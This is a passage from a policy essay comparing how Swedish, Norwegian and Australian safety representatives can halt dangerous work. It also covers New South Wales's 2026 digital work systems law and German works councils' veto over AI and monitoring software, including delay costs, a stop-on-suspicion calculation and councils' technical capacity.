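Swedish workplaces with at least five regular employees must have a safety representative (*skyddsombud*). According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's report *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), the local union with a collective agreement nearly always appoints them, usually for three years. If there is no such union, the employees choose the representative. Unions counted about 96,000 representatives in 2023 and early 2024.

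Chapter 6, section 7 of the Work Environment Act lets a representative stop work that poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health. A chair that damages someone's back over ten years may be a serious danger but not an immediate one. The rule also protects workers hired from another company, but not customers or patients. If a hospital's dosing software endangers only patients, the staff's representative cannot use this power to stop it.

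The representative must first raise the danger with the employer and may stop the work only if that doesn't resolve it. Pappers, the paper workers' union, provides a form, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). The representative uses it to describe the danger and what might happen if work continued, and to note whether management was contacted and how it responded. The representative can give the order verbally but must then put it in writing.

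The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes what happens after a representative stops work. If the employer agrees that the work is dangerous, it removes the danger, and work resumes once the representative is satisfied. Nobody needs to contact the authority. If the employer disagrees, it has to call the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next but sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately. Both sides have three weeks to appeal to an administrative court.

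The work stays stopped until the authority decides, so the employer has good reason to call the authority quickly. A German works council, by contrast, must persuade a judge before it can halt a running system.

A representative does not have to pay for the losses a stop causes, even if the inspector finds no danger. This matters because a halted paper mill could lose more in a day than the representative earns in a year. The protection applies to stops made under this provision, so a representative who halted work for an obviously different purpose probably could not rely on it.

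A representative can stop solitary work if safety requires it, even without an immediate and serious danger. If a company replaced one of two night guards with camera software, the representative could object to the remaining guard working alone, even if the software worked perfectly.

### Norway and Australia

Norway's rule, section 6-3 of its Working Environment Act, relies more explicitly on the representative's judgement. Representatives may halt work if they consider employees' life or health to be in immediate danger and nothing else can avert the danger promptly. They may halt only as much work as they consider necessary, and must report the stop and the reason to the employer without delay. The stop lasts until the Labour Inspection Authority decides whether work may continue. As in Sweden, representatives are not liable for the company's losses from the stop.

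Most Australian states and territories have adopted the country's model Work Health and Safety Act. Under section 85, health and safety representatives can direct workers to stop if they have a reasonable concern about a serious risk from "immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". Representatives must have completed training, and must first consult the business and try to resolve the matter. If the danger is too urgent, they can consult after the stop. The business may give the workers other suitable work in the meantime.

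In Australia, either side can ask the regulator to send an inspector to help resolve the dispute, but the stop does not automatically last until an inspector rules. The model Act protects representatives who act in good faith from personal liability, and lets a court or tribunal disqualify a representative who uses these powers for an improper purpose.

### A lay stop followed by expert review

In all three countries, an employee without specialist knowledge can act before an expert has examined the danger. The employee only has to judge whether the work looks dangerous enough to pause. An operator who smells burning can make that judgement without knowing which part has failed, and the inspector can identify the part later.

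Giving one employee so much power is acceptable because the review is fast. A mistaken stop that lasts a day is an expensive nuisance, but one that lasted as long as a German conciliation procedure could ruin a small firm. Protection from damages matters because representatives who risked their savings would wait until they were certain, and by then someone might be hurt. Whether stopping work on suspicion is worthwhile depends on how the losses from a false alarm compare with the harm the stop might prevent.

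Unlike a works council, a safety representative must name a danger, and an inspector may reject that claim the next morning. The stop is therefore much faster than codetermination but gives employees far less bargaining power. Stopping first and reviewing afterward could also be useful for AI outside the workplace, but only if an expert body could review an AI system as quickly as an inspector reviews a scaffold.

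### How often representatives use the power

*Årsredovisning 2025*, the annual report of the Swedish authority Arbetsmiljöverket, counts the stops that employers asked the authority to review. It also counts requests under a slower procedure, in which a representative asks the authority to act on a risk while work continues.

| Year | Stops referred by employers | Inspections after stops | Requests under the slower procedure |
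|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 | 606 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 | 485 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 | 523 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 | 424 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 | 469 |

There are about 96,000 representatives, so 112 referrals is roughly one for every 850 representatives in a year. The number of stops is higher, because the authority does not hear of those that employers accept. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the cases in 2025, education for 19 and transport for 12. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment.

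In 2025, the authority received more than two cases for every inspection it carried out. It often gets the two sides to talk and they find a solution themselves, so it makes no decision. In other cases it decides from documents and telephone calls. The low number of inspections therefore doesn't mean that most stops were unfounded.

The annual report does not give the share of stops that inspectors upheld, so readers cannot tell how often representatives were right. It also omits the average time inspectors took. The authority's promise of a visit on the same or the following day describes its normal practice, and there is no published average to check it against.

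### Robots, apps and scoring software

The Swedish figures are grouped by industry, so a stop directed at an algorithm would not be identifiable in them. The most common reasons for stops suggest that such cases are rare, if they happen at all.

The rule fits robots well because, if a robot arm swings into a walkway, a representative can see the danger and an inspector can confirm it on the spot. Swedish inspectors already do similar work with conventional machines. In a 2025 campaign they visited 1,325 workplaces, mostly to check stationary machinery, and found pillar drills and lathes without guards over their moving parts. They banned all work on these machines until the employers had made them safe.

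Software that assigns work is harder to stop because the danger arises in the work rather than in the program. Suppose a delivery company's app sends the company's employed riders onto icy roads. Their representative can order them to stop riding, but the order does not switch off the app, which can keep dispatching riders in other cities. The company might also remove the immediate danger by suspending deliveries until the ice melts, without changing how the app sets delivery times.

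The insurer's call-scoring software would rarely meet the threshold. Constant scoring may make employees ill over several months, but a representative would struggle to show that it poses an immediate and serious danger on any given day.

### New South Wales and digital work systems

In February 2026, the parliament of New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, narrowly passed a bill to bring such software under the state's safety law. Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an Australian first. The bill covers any "digital work system", defined as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform.

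A business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. When a system allocates work, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) also requires the business to consider whether the allocation leads to excessive workloads, performance metrics or monitoring, or to unlawful discrimination. If an insurer in Sydney used call scores to send its fastest agents more calls, it would have to consider whether their workload was excessive, even if no one had yet fallen ill.

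The law also helps unions examine these systems. Union officials with an entry permit from the state's Industrial Relations Commission can already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law, including a digital one. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, the new element is a right to demand reasonable assistance from the business. That could make a practical difference, since an official who may inspect an algorithm but has no login or explanation will learn little. DLA Piper's *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations* puts the maximum penalty for refusing at 121 penalty units for an individual and 607 for a corporation. (State law sets fines in these units.)

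The official must give at least 48 hours' notice, so the power is unsuitable for emergencies, and the official cannot use it to switch anything off. An official who finds a danger would have to involve the regulator or a health and safety representative, who could use section 85 if the danger were urgent enough. The law firm Holding Redlich expects inspectors to rely on education at first, and possibly on improvement notices. The regulator has promised about 20 specialist inspectors who will cover psychosocial risks, such as excessive workloads, and also look at digital systems.

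Most of the law is not yet in force, so there is no experience of how the new union access works. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* records that the Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions needed to prepare guidelines on union access have started. The regulator has planned two rounds of targeted consultation, followed by four to six weeks of public consultation. The access power can start no sooner than one month after the regulator publishes the guidelines. Mallesons' *New AI-related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* explains that, even then, union officials cannot use the power in workplaces that the guidelines do not cover.

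The rest of Australia may follow. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) received 118 responses to a September 2025 discussion paper. In its submission, the national union confederation ACTU (2026) asked for stronger rights for safety representatives and unions. The finished review came out in October 2026 and, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), recommends stronger worker representation and a national strategy on AI to address surveillance, work allocation and work intensity. Governments would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

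### Would representatives misuse it?

A union in a pay dispute could be tempted to claim a danger falsely on the day a stoppage would most hurt the employer. Employers in New South Wales have a related worry, according to Global Workplace Insider, that unions could use what they learn about a company's systems through the new access right in bargaining or industrial action. The Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv wants to loosen the tie between safety representatives and unions. It proposes opening the role fully to employees outside the union and replacing the regional representatives, who cover small firms, with independent advisers.

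The Swedish figures give little support to the fear that safety representatives widely misuse stops. An employer that suspects a pretext can call the authority and may get a decision within a day, yet employers referred at most 112 stops a year between 2021 and 2025. Because a decision can come so quickly, a stop is also of little use in a long dispute. The figures don't show motives in individual cases, though, and some employers may have given in to a doubtful stop because fixing the complaint was easier than arguing.

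There is better evidence that representatives hesitate to confront their employers. For its 2024 report, Arbetsmiljöverket commissioned focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Both sides said that conflict with the employer discourages people from taking the role. Participants from LO, the confederation of mainly blue-collar unions, added that others may see representatives as troublemakers, which is a particular risk for people in insecure jobs.

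In *Skyddsombudsundersökning 2025* (2025), a survey by the transport workers' union Transport, 18 percent of safety representatives said they had been obstructed in their work, and another 15 percent said this happened sometimes. More than three quarters saw at least some risk of fatal accidents in their area. The union has an interest in such findings, and a general risk of death doesn't justify stopping work on a particular day. Still, protecting representatives from liability for damages evidently doesn't remove the other risks of speaking up.

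### Harm that is never immediate

The more serious weakness concerns harm that builds up slowly or appears only in statistics. Swedish practice is somewhat more flexible than the words "immediate and serious" suggest. In 2021, 30 of the 103 stops that employers referred concerned Covid-19, although nobody could know which passenger or patient would infect an employee. Representatives also stop work because of the indoor environment, which may cause harm gradually. But the authority does not publish outcomes, so these cases show only what representatives considered dangerous enough to stop work, and inspectors may have disagreed.

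The Australian wording fits slow harm better, because the exposure has to be imminent but the injury does not. A worker about to breathe in asbestos fibres faces an immediate exposure, even if the disease would take decades to appear. Software arguably exposes employees to an unhealthy pace of work in the same way. The representative would still have to show a serious risk, which is harder for stress than for asbestos.

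Swedish law directs most gradual risks to the slower procedure. The Government of Sweden's *Work Environment Act* (1977) requires employers to adapt working conditions to people's differing physical and mental capabilities, and software that sets one pace for everybody could breach that duty without putting anyone in immediate danger. A representative would first ask the employer to correct the problem. The representative could then ask the Swedish Work Environment Authority to intervene, as the authority's *Request for action on working conditions and working hours* explains. The software would keep running while the authority considered the request. Representatives made 469 such requests in 2025, about four times the number of disputed stops.

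Even that procedure requires someone to notice the problem. Suppose scheduling software raises a haulage firm's accident rate from one to two in every 10,000 shifts. With 100 drivers who each work 250 shifts a year, the firm would expect five accidents a year instead of two or three, a difference that could easily be chance. No single shift would look dangerous to the drivers or their representative. Someone might have to compare records from many firms using the same software to see the pattern, and a safety representative sees only one workplace.

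## What the veto costs in time

A right to refuse can cause delay in two ways. A useful system may stand idle while the employer and the works council negotiate, and a harmful one may keep running while someone tries to stop it. A reform that shortens one delay can lengthen the other. For example, if employers may start a system before reaching an agreement, both useful and harmful systems will start sooner.

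### How long consent takes

Nobody knows how long German employers and works councils usually need to agree on a system. They don't have to register their agreements, and conciliation committees don't report to any authority, so there are no official figures. The Deutscher Juristentag (2026), a forum of German lawyers that debates law reform, notes in its outline for a labour law debate that employers often criticise lengthy conciliation. Their complaints don't show how long a typical case takes.

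The law sets time limits for only part of the procedure. If the two sides can't agree on a chair, the labour court should deliver its decision within two weeks of the application and must do so within four. The losing side then has two weeks to appeal. The committee has to start work without delay, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing, and members have to schedule meetings around the chair, who may be a full-time judge. A contested case could plausibly take several months. The 20-week figure used below is an assumption rather than an average.

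The committee's fees are easier to estimate. By custom, an outside member receives seven-tenths of the chair's fee. If the chair charges 10,000 euros and each side brings one outside member, the employer pays 24,000 euros, plus any legal fees. A few weeks' delay to a system the business needs can cost far more than these fees.

Staff may already be using AI at work while they wait for an official system. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue of the German trade union federation's newsletter, cites a 2024 survey of about 9,800 employees by the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Among those who had increased their use of AI over five years, the employer had officially introduced the most important application in only 48.6 percent of cases. The survey also found that 36.4 percent of respondents wanted to use AI at work but could not or were not yet allowed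 to. The figures do not show how many of them were waiting for a works council, and a company may withhold a tool for many other reasons. Where staff already use a chatbot privately, the employer loses less than the full value of the official tool during a delay, and the delay also protects staff less.

### Do works councils slow technology down?

If negotiating with works councils seriously delayed new technology, establishments with a council should have less of it. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) tests this using a large annual survey of German establishments. On average, those with a council were less well equipped with digital technology than comparable ones without. The relationship reversed where many employees did physically demanding work, perhaps because councils welcome machines that reduce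 physical strain. The study predates generative AI and measures how much technology an establishment has, not how long it took to introduce it.

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews studies of individual companies and compares whole countries before and after codetermination reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s. The company studies point to zero or small positive effects on firms and workers, and the country comparisons show no effect on the economy as a whole. This makes it unlikely that codetermination does great economic damage. However, one proposed explanation is that the laws give workers little real authority, and the right over monitoring software is among the stronger codetermination rights. This right could still have a large effect on particular software projects, even if codetermination has a small effect on average.

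Unions cite more favourable figures. According to DGB, the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, found that incomes in establishments with a works council were 10 percent higher three years after they introduced robots, and that productivity was 30 percent higher than in establishments without one. Because the comparison covers only plants that installed robots, it can show that robots and works councils work well together after installation, but not how many installations were delayed or abandoned in negotiation. *Mitbestimmte Unternehmen sind bei Digitalisierung erfolgreicher*, a press release from the DGB's research foundation, the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, makes a similar claim for codetermined companies. It also warns about a planned European company form that unions see as a threat to board seats, so the claim may have little to do with works councils.

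Company size distorts any simple comparison of AI use between companies with and without works councils. In an IG Metall survey of works councils in 2,600 companies, 27 percent of companies used AI, but the share was 75 percent among those with at least 3,000 employees. Large companies are also the most likely to have a council. Ignoring size could therefore make councils appear to triple AI use even if they had no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 large and 100 small companies, 80 of the large ones and 20 of the small ones use AI, while 90 of the large ones and 5 of the small ones have a council. If councils make no difference to AI use among companies of the same size, 77 percent of companies with a council use AI, against 26 percent of those without.

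The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Employees may elect a council because they fear a wave of automation or because management has treated them badly, and the same fear or mistreatment would then also cause trouble with new software. A convincing study would compare similar companies planning similar systems and count the plans they gave up.

Employers' own evidence points to data protection, rather than works councils, as the main obstacle to AI. *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), a February position paper by the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA) opposing new EU rules, cites a 2023 survey in which 85 percent of companies called data protection the greatest obstacle to AI, 81 percent feared further legal restrictions and 76 percent felt unsettled by unclear rules. The BDA was addressing Brussels, so it had reason to stress legislation, and works councils may well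 be the bodies that raise data protection. Still, only 37 percent of German companies used AI, according to research the BDA cites, and the great majority of establishments have no works council that could block it. The German Economic Institute (IW), which is close to employers, puts the share with a council at 7 percent, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber* reports. Those establishments employ about a third of private-sector staff, so the veto could hold back AI in big companies, but it wouldn't explain why small ones don't use it.

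### What an employer would pay to avoid the wait

A council can gain from the power to make an employer wait, even if it rarely refuses consent. Suppose the insurer buys an AI assistant that writes up the notes after each call. It saves each of 200 agents five hours a week, or 40,000 euros a week in total at 40 euros an hour. The assistant also records who handled which call, so the insurer needs the council's consent. If the council refuses and conciliation takes 20 weeks, the insurer misses out on 800,000 euros in savings.

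The insurer therefore gains by conceding anything that costs it less than 800,000 euros, whatever the merits of the council's objection. The council might ask for strict limits on the call records, which would fit the purpose of the right, or for a bonus or job guarantee that has nothing to do with monitoring. Economists call it a hold-up when one party extracts a concession because the other would lose too much by waiting or walking away. The 800,000 euro limit rises if the insurer expects the committee to eventually impose expensive conditions, since agreeing now would avoid those too.

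The limit depends on how much the employer wants the system and hardly at all on how closely it monitors people. An intrusive tool that saves 2,000 euros a week gives the council 40,000 euros of bargaining power over the same 20 weeks, while a harmless log attached to a very valuable tool gives the council twenty times as much.

Several things keep councils from collecting the full amount. Council members hold an unpaid office and cannot take money for their votes, so any concession has to benefit the staff. The agents may want the assistant themselves, because it relieves them of a tedious task. In IG Metall's survey, 73 percent of works councils said AI made work easier. If a council delays a popular tool over an unrelated demand, its members have to justify the delay at the next election. They also have to negotiate shifts and overtime with the same management next month.

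Employers can reduce the loss most by starting talks early. If the insurer opens talks 16 weeks before the assistant is ready, a 20-week procedure delays the assistant by only four weeks, and the most the council can extract by delay alone falls from 800,000 to 160,000 euros. If the insurer starts 20 weeks ahead, that amount falls to zero. The duty to inform the council during planning already encourages employers to start early.

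Early talks save less time when a company buys a finished AI service. It can subscribe in an afternoon, so nearly all of the 20 weeks is lost time. That is about a quarter of the 18 months Brenscheidt expects a tool to last. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* suggests a toleration agreement, much like the one Gehrmann and colleagues describe, to cover the time until the works agreement is signed. The employer then loses nothing by waiting, so the council loses its leverage and regains it only if the toleration has a fixed end date.

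### Does early involvement save time later?

Unions reply that counting only the weeks before a system starts leaves out the time lost afterwards. Staff who had no say may avoid a tool, work around it or use it badly. The DGB believes that starting codetermination before a company buys its software saves effort and makes the introduction smoother.

The argument is plausible, and some evidence supports its premise. DGB cites an analysis by the researchers Davenport and Srinivasan, who surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025. They describe how employees who fear for their jobs lose trust, avoid AI tools or deliberately slow their introduction. DGB also cites an OECD finding that employers who consult their staff and their representatives report better productivity and working conditions. But these employers may also be better managed in other ways, and they are judging their own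 decisions.

The trade union IG Metall has tried the approach with its own staff of about 2,500. Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern* reports that staff first experimented with AI together within a protected framework, and that binding agreements were then based on what they learned. The agreements are meant to encourage more use of AI and, in some cases, to rule it out. However, a trade union is not a typical employer, and we can't tell from one case how long the introduction would have taken without the experiments.

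None of this evidence measures the time that matters, which runs from the first plan until most of the intended users work with the system. If early talks take ten weeks longer but prevent fifteen weeks of resistance, the system reaches that point five weeks sooner, but the same talks delay it by ten weeks if the staff would have accepted the tool anyway.

DGB lists IBM, Bosch, Deutsche Telekom, the city of Stuttgart and the Federal Employment Agency as models, but adds that their methods work because the employers chose them out of self-interest, and that the methods haven't spread widely. That is a reason for caution about these best-known successes, since companies that expect cooperation to fail don't volunteer and are therefore missing from the list. Making such procedures compulsory, as DGB wants, would extend them to those companies. Fraunhofer IAO's *Gute Arbeit mit KI* (2026), ten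 principles that the applied research institute drew up with the services union ver.di in November, also ties innovation to the interests of employees. It shows that the idea has support outside the unions, but it is a position paper and doesn't test it.

### The reform dispute of 2026

According to *German Government Reform Package* (2026), an overview by the law firm Orrick, the federal government's July 2026 plan to speed up the introduction of AI was one of 34 measures to support growth, and it relied on employers and unions to help work out the details. Employers and unions have since taken opposing positions.

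At the beginning of September, the BDA called for deadlines for participation and agreement throughout the Act, Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports. It also wants employers to be able to decide provisionally in particularly urgent cases, without the council's consent or a ruling by the conciliation committee. The BDA's president, Rainer Dulger, argued that lost orders and delayed digitalisation eventually lead to job losses as well.

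AI did not create the demand for deadlines. BDA's *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen* (2021) had already pointed to a rule in Section 113 of the Act that, between 1996 and 1998, set a three-month limit, conciliation included, on talks about plant closures and other major changes. An employer may in the end carry out such changes without the council's agreement, and the deadline set the point at which it had consulted for long enough. Under Section 87 the employer has no such right, so a deadline there needs a rule for what happens when it expires.

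If the employer may act alone once a time limit expires, the veto becomes a consultation right with a waiting period. In the example of the call notes, the most the council could extract would fall from 800,000 to 520,000 euros with a limit of 13 weeks. An employer that wanted no restrictions could also wait for the limit to expire instead of negotiating. With a deadline for the conciliation committee instead, the system would stay off until the committee ruled, which it would have to do by a fixed date. The employer would wait less and the staff would keep their protection, but rulings on complicated software might be hasty.

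Provisional decisions would remove the wait in urgent cases, so their effect would depend on what counts as urgent. An employer losing 40,000 euros a week could call almost any useful project urgent. Requiring the employer to go to court within three days if the council disputes the urgency, as with provisional hiring, would make unfounded claims riskier. Even so, provisional use of an AI system would be harder to reverse than a provisional hire, because managers would remember any performance data they saw before the court refused.

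Regional employers' associations want similar changes. vbw's *Flexibilisierung der Personalarbeit* (January 2026), from Bavaria, proposes deadlines to speed up codetermination. Südwesttextil's *Modernisierung der betrieblichen Mitbestimmung*, from the textile employers of south-western Germany, would also limit the grounds on which a council may refuse under Section 87. Of all these proposals, this limit deals most directly with hold-ups, because a council that had to give a permitted reason could no longer refuse consent to software simply to get a bonus.

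IG Metall rejected the BDA's plan the next day. Its board member for codetermination, André Arenz, threatened "bitter resistance" to anyone who treats councils' rights as a nuisance, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*. Arenz argued that codetermined companies do better work and that councils stop management from deciding alone at the employees' expense. The union wants a more modern Act, simpler elections and more codetermination.

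The DGB had settled its own demands in May, when its congress adopted an amended version of *Mitbestimmung bewahren und weiterentwickeln*. The motion says councils should be able to take the initiative on every matter subject to codetermination, which would let the hospital's council demand a log of who used the dosing software. It says they should also be able to force an employer to agree on a procedure for introducing new technology such as AI. It also calls for a claim to have violations stopped and their consequences undone. Courts already grant such a claim under Section 87, but a statute would keep them from withdrawing it.

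These demands would strengthen councils but would not necessarily slow them down. A compulsory procedure could separate harmless systems from intrusive ones and let the harmless ones through quickly, as voluntary frameworks do now. The DGB also wants companies to release one council member from other work full time once they have 100 employees, instead of 200. That would cost employers a salary, but a council with more time to read fact sheets can answer sooner. An initiative right, however, could give the committee more disputes to handle.

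The federal states lean towards the unions. In a resolution, the Bundesrat (2025), which represents them, called for a comprehensive reform that would preserve and strengthen works councils. But in December 2026 the BDA and the DGB still could not agree on the role of codetermination, although they reached a common position on the opportunities of AI for the economy, according to the news report *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026). A joint proposal of the kind the government had hoped for in July therefore seems unlikely to come soon.

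### When to stop on suspicion

Delay in stopping a harmful system is a different problem, because someone has to decide before the facts are known. A simple calculation shows when it is better to stop a system first and examine it afterwards, as Swedish safety representatives do with dangerous work.

Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, and *L* the harm it would then do if it kept running during the review. Let *b* be the benefit lost on each day the system is off, and *T* the number of days the review takes. Leaving the system on costs *p* × *L* on average. Switching it off costs *b* × *T*. Stopping therefore pays if

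*p* × *L* > *b* × *T*.

Suppose a system is worth 50,000 euros a day, a review takes three days and there is a 2 percent chance that the system is dangerous. Each stop costs 150,000 euros, so 50 stops cost 7.5 million. On average, 49 of them would be false alarms, so the one justified stop must prevent more than 7.5 million euros of harm for the stops to pay for themselves. If it prevented 20 million euros of harm, the stops would be worthwhile overall, but someone who judged the veto by how often the suspicions were correct would see 49 mistakes and want to abolish it.

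The table gives the smallest harm that justifies a stop for the same system when the review takes longer or the suspicion is stronger.

| Length of review | Probability of danger 2 percent | Probability of danger 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.5 million euros | 0.5 million euros |
| 3 days | 7.5 million euros | 1.5 million euros |
| 30 days | 75 million euros | 15 million euros |
| 20 weeks | 350 million euros | 70 million euros |

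If a review took as long as the assumed conciliation procedure, a 2 percent suspicion would justify stopping a system only if the suspected harm were disastrous. Fast review therefore makes it reasonable to stop a system on much weaker evidence. The same calculation applies to a system that is not yet in use, though the daily loss is usually smaller because nobody depends on it yet.

The table assumes a single harm of fixed size, such as a fatal accident or a large data leak. Other harms grow with every day the system runs. If a dangerous system does *h* euros of harm a day, then *L* equals *h* × *T*. The number of days then cancels out, and stopping pays if *p* × *h* > *b*. At 2 percent, the daily harm would have to exceed 2.5 million euros, however short the review. A faster review reduces the cost of a mistaken stop, but it also reduces the harm that a justified stop prevents.

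Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the dangerous systems, the other half go back into operation and may do the same harm a few days later. The threshold then doubles from 7.5 million euros to 15 million. A quick review can be worse than a slower one if it misses most of the dangers the slower one would find.

The daily benefit of a system can be overestimated or underestimated. An insurer whose call notes wait for three days can catch up on some of them later, so it loses less than three days of benefit. A hospital that switches off software that warns of dangerous drug combinations may harm patients, and that harm should be counted as part of the lost benefit. It is often possible to stop only one function or one site, which preserves more of the benefit while keeping some of the protection.

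The rule adds up gains and losses without considering who bears them. If the insurer's scoring software makes 200 agents ill at an average cost of 100 euros a day each, the harm is 20,000 euros a day. If the benefit is 50,000 euros a day, the rule would let the software run even if the harm were certain. The agents could reasonably object that the insurer's larger gain doesn't entitle anyone to make them ill. A right to consent would address that objection by letting them refuse or demand compensation.

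The threshold also depends on who estimates the probability of danger. An operator has a reason to understate it, and people who bear the harm but none of the cost of a stop have a reason to overstate it. Lowering the estimate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent raises the threshold from 7.5 million to 75 million euros, and a new AI system may have no record of past failures to check either estimate against.

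## Whether representatives can judge an AI system

Deciding whether to stop an AI system requires estimating how dangerous it is. In a German company, this task falls partly to works council members, who may be fitters, accountants or call-centre agents. Their colleagues elect them without any test of technical knowledge. The Works Constitution Act tries to make up for this by giving them access to documents, paid training and outside experts.

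### An expert at the employer's expense

Section 80, as reproduced by Haufe, requires the employer to supply the documents the council needs and make knowledgeable employees available to answer its questions. The employer must consider the council's suggestions about which employees to ask, unless operational needs prevent this. The insurer's council could therefore ask for the IT specialist who set up the call-scoring software instead of a manager who has only seen the sales presentation.

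The council also decides which of its members go on training courses. Section 37(6) gives them paid leave for a course that teaches what the council needs for its work, and the employer bears the cost. The employer doesn't have to approve the course first, but it can argue in court that the council didn't need the course.

Internal documents and courses are not always enough. *Gut beraten!* (Michalke, Grüninger and Ruf, 2018), a guide from a union-linked advice centre, describes system documents that are incomplete, badly organised and written partly in English and partly in IT jargon. Some councils find it hard even to ask the right questions.

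Councils have been able to call in outside experts since 1972, but only where this is necessary, and the courts used to interpret this strictly. On 4 June 1987 the Federal Labour Court ruled against a council that wanted experts to find out whether its employer's computer systems could monitor staff. According to the decision, published by Haufe, the council first had to use its right to information and try to acquire the knowledge itself.

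Since 2021, an expert counts as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer can no longer tell the council to ask the IT department or read a textbook first. But the rule covers only AI, so they may argue about whether a program is AI.

The council and the employer also still have to agree on who the expert is, what the expert will do and what it will cost. Michalke and colleagues advise councils to submit a detailed offer with the number of days, the daily rate and any travel expenses, because the employer's silence does not count as agreement. If the employer refuses, the council has to go to the labour court and cannot just hire the expert and bill the employer. For major changes to a business, such as fundamentally new working methods, however, section 111 of the Act lets councils in companies with more than 300 employees engage an adviser without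 the employer's agreement.

Grasy reports that many employers play down the need for an expert despite the 2021 rule. But an employer that wants its system soon has little reason to refuse one. An expert would cost 7,500 euros for five days at 1,500 euros a day, less than a fifth of the 40,000 euros the insurer loses each week its note-writing assistant is not in use.

BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, opposed the rule in May 2021. It told the Bundestag that IT negotiations already took immense effort and often produced only an agreement that the employer would not use any performance data, and that experts would add to the cost. It suggested that the council should lose its right if the employer made a binding promise not to monitor staff. That would save the expert's fee in simple cases, but the council would have to discover any misuse itself, as it would under Bitkom's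 proposal to narrow the right.

### When the employer does not know the answer

An expert can interpret information but cannot supply what the employer doesn't have. When the employer buys in a system, only the provider knows many of the important facts, and the council has no rights against the provider. *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (Schmidt, 2025) lists further information rights, for example on personnel planning, but these too are rights against the employer.

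vbw's *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2025), a model agreement from the Bavarian employers, lets the employer pass on the provider's own description of an update. The employer doesn't have to report security and stability updates. New modules always require notice, but a new agreement is necessary only if an update fundamentally changes something subject to codetermination. Employer and council would often have to judge that from the provider's release notes. If the provider retrains its scoring model and announces "improved accuracy", neither of them learns whether older agents now get lower scores.

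Grasy proposes a clause requiring the employer to obtain information from the provider about bias in the training data and share it with the council. This puts the duty on the party that has a contract with the provider. A large insurer may get an answer, but a firm with 50 licences may have to accept a refusal. The provider may not know the answer, because the opacity that Ranft and Wannöffel describe affects developers too.

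An employer that can't answer questions about an AI system still needs the council's consent. Möllenkamp, of the Lübeck labour court, explains that under the 2021 rule on selection guidelines, an employer cannot take the criteria out of codetermination by letting AI generate them, even if it doesn't know them itself. With monitoring software, the council can withhold consent until it gets an answer. If the employer then calls the conciliation committee, the neutral chair lacks the same information. The committee can still impose conditions that protect staff whatever the answer is, such as a ban on using call scores in appraisals.

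### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Works councils have regulated software for decades, mostly with tools that suit conventional programs. The tools Grasy names are lists of permitted data, rules on who may see what, limits on connections between systems, and a general ban on monitoring with listed exceptions. In a conventional personnel system, the same input always produces the same output, and the data are stored in fields separate from the program. A council that doesn't want team leaders to compare sick days can have the sick-day field locked and later check that it is still locked.

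A machine-learning AI system develops its rules from training data. A neural network mixes rules and information together, so there may be no line of code where representatives can read a rule and no data field they can lock. The network calculates probabilities, so it can give a false answer that sounds right. It can also reproduce inequalities in its training data.

General-purpose tools are even harder to restrict, because a chatbot will attempt almost any task a user can describe. Grasy concludes that permissions and locked data fields no longer usefully restrict many generative AI systems. At the insurer, a team leader could paste a list of absences into the company chatbot and ask which agents to dismiss, even though the company didn't buy it for that purpose.

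Grasy therefore wants agreements to focus on a system's effects on employees, such as changes in their workload, health or pay. Council members know these subjects well, but they now have to predict effects, which is harder than checking a list of data fields.

### What studies of works councils found

Nobody seems to have tested how often works councils judge an AI system correctly. The available studies rely largely on council members' self-reports and mostly cover councils that were already interested in AI.

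Köhne, von Richthofen and Send (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung*, report on a three-hour online workshop that the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society held in January 2022 with 26 works council members and trade unionists. The participants said that councils often lacked technical competence, that suitable trainers and experts were hard to find, and that employers and manufacturers disclosed too little. They disagreed about how deeply a council needs to understand the technology. Some worried that if a council left AI entirely to its IT committee, it would overlook effects outside IT. Most participants belonged to an IG Metall network on AI and automation, so the average council probably knew less than they did. The workshop also took place before ChatGPT appeared, and councils have had almost five years to learn since then.

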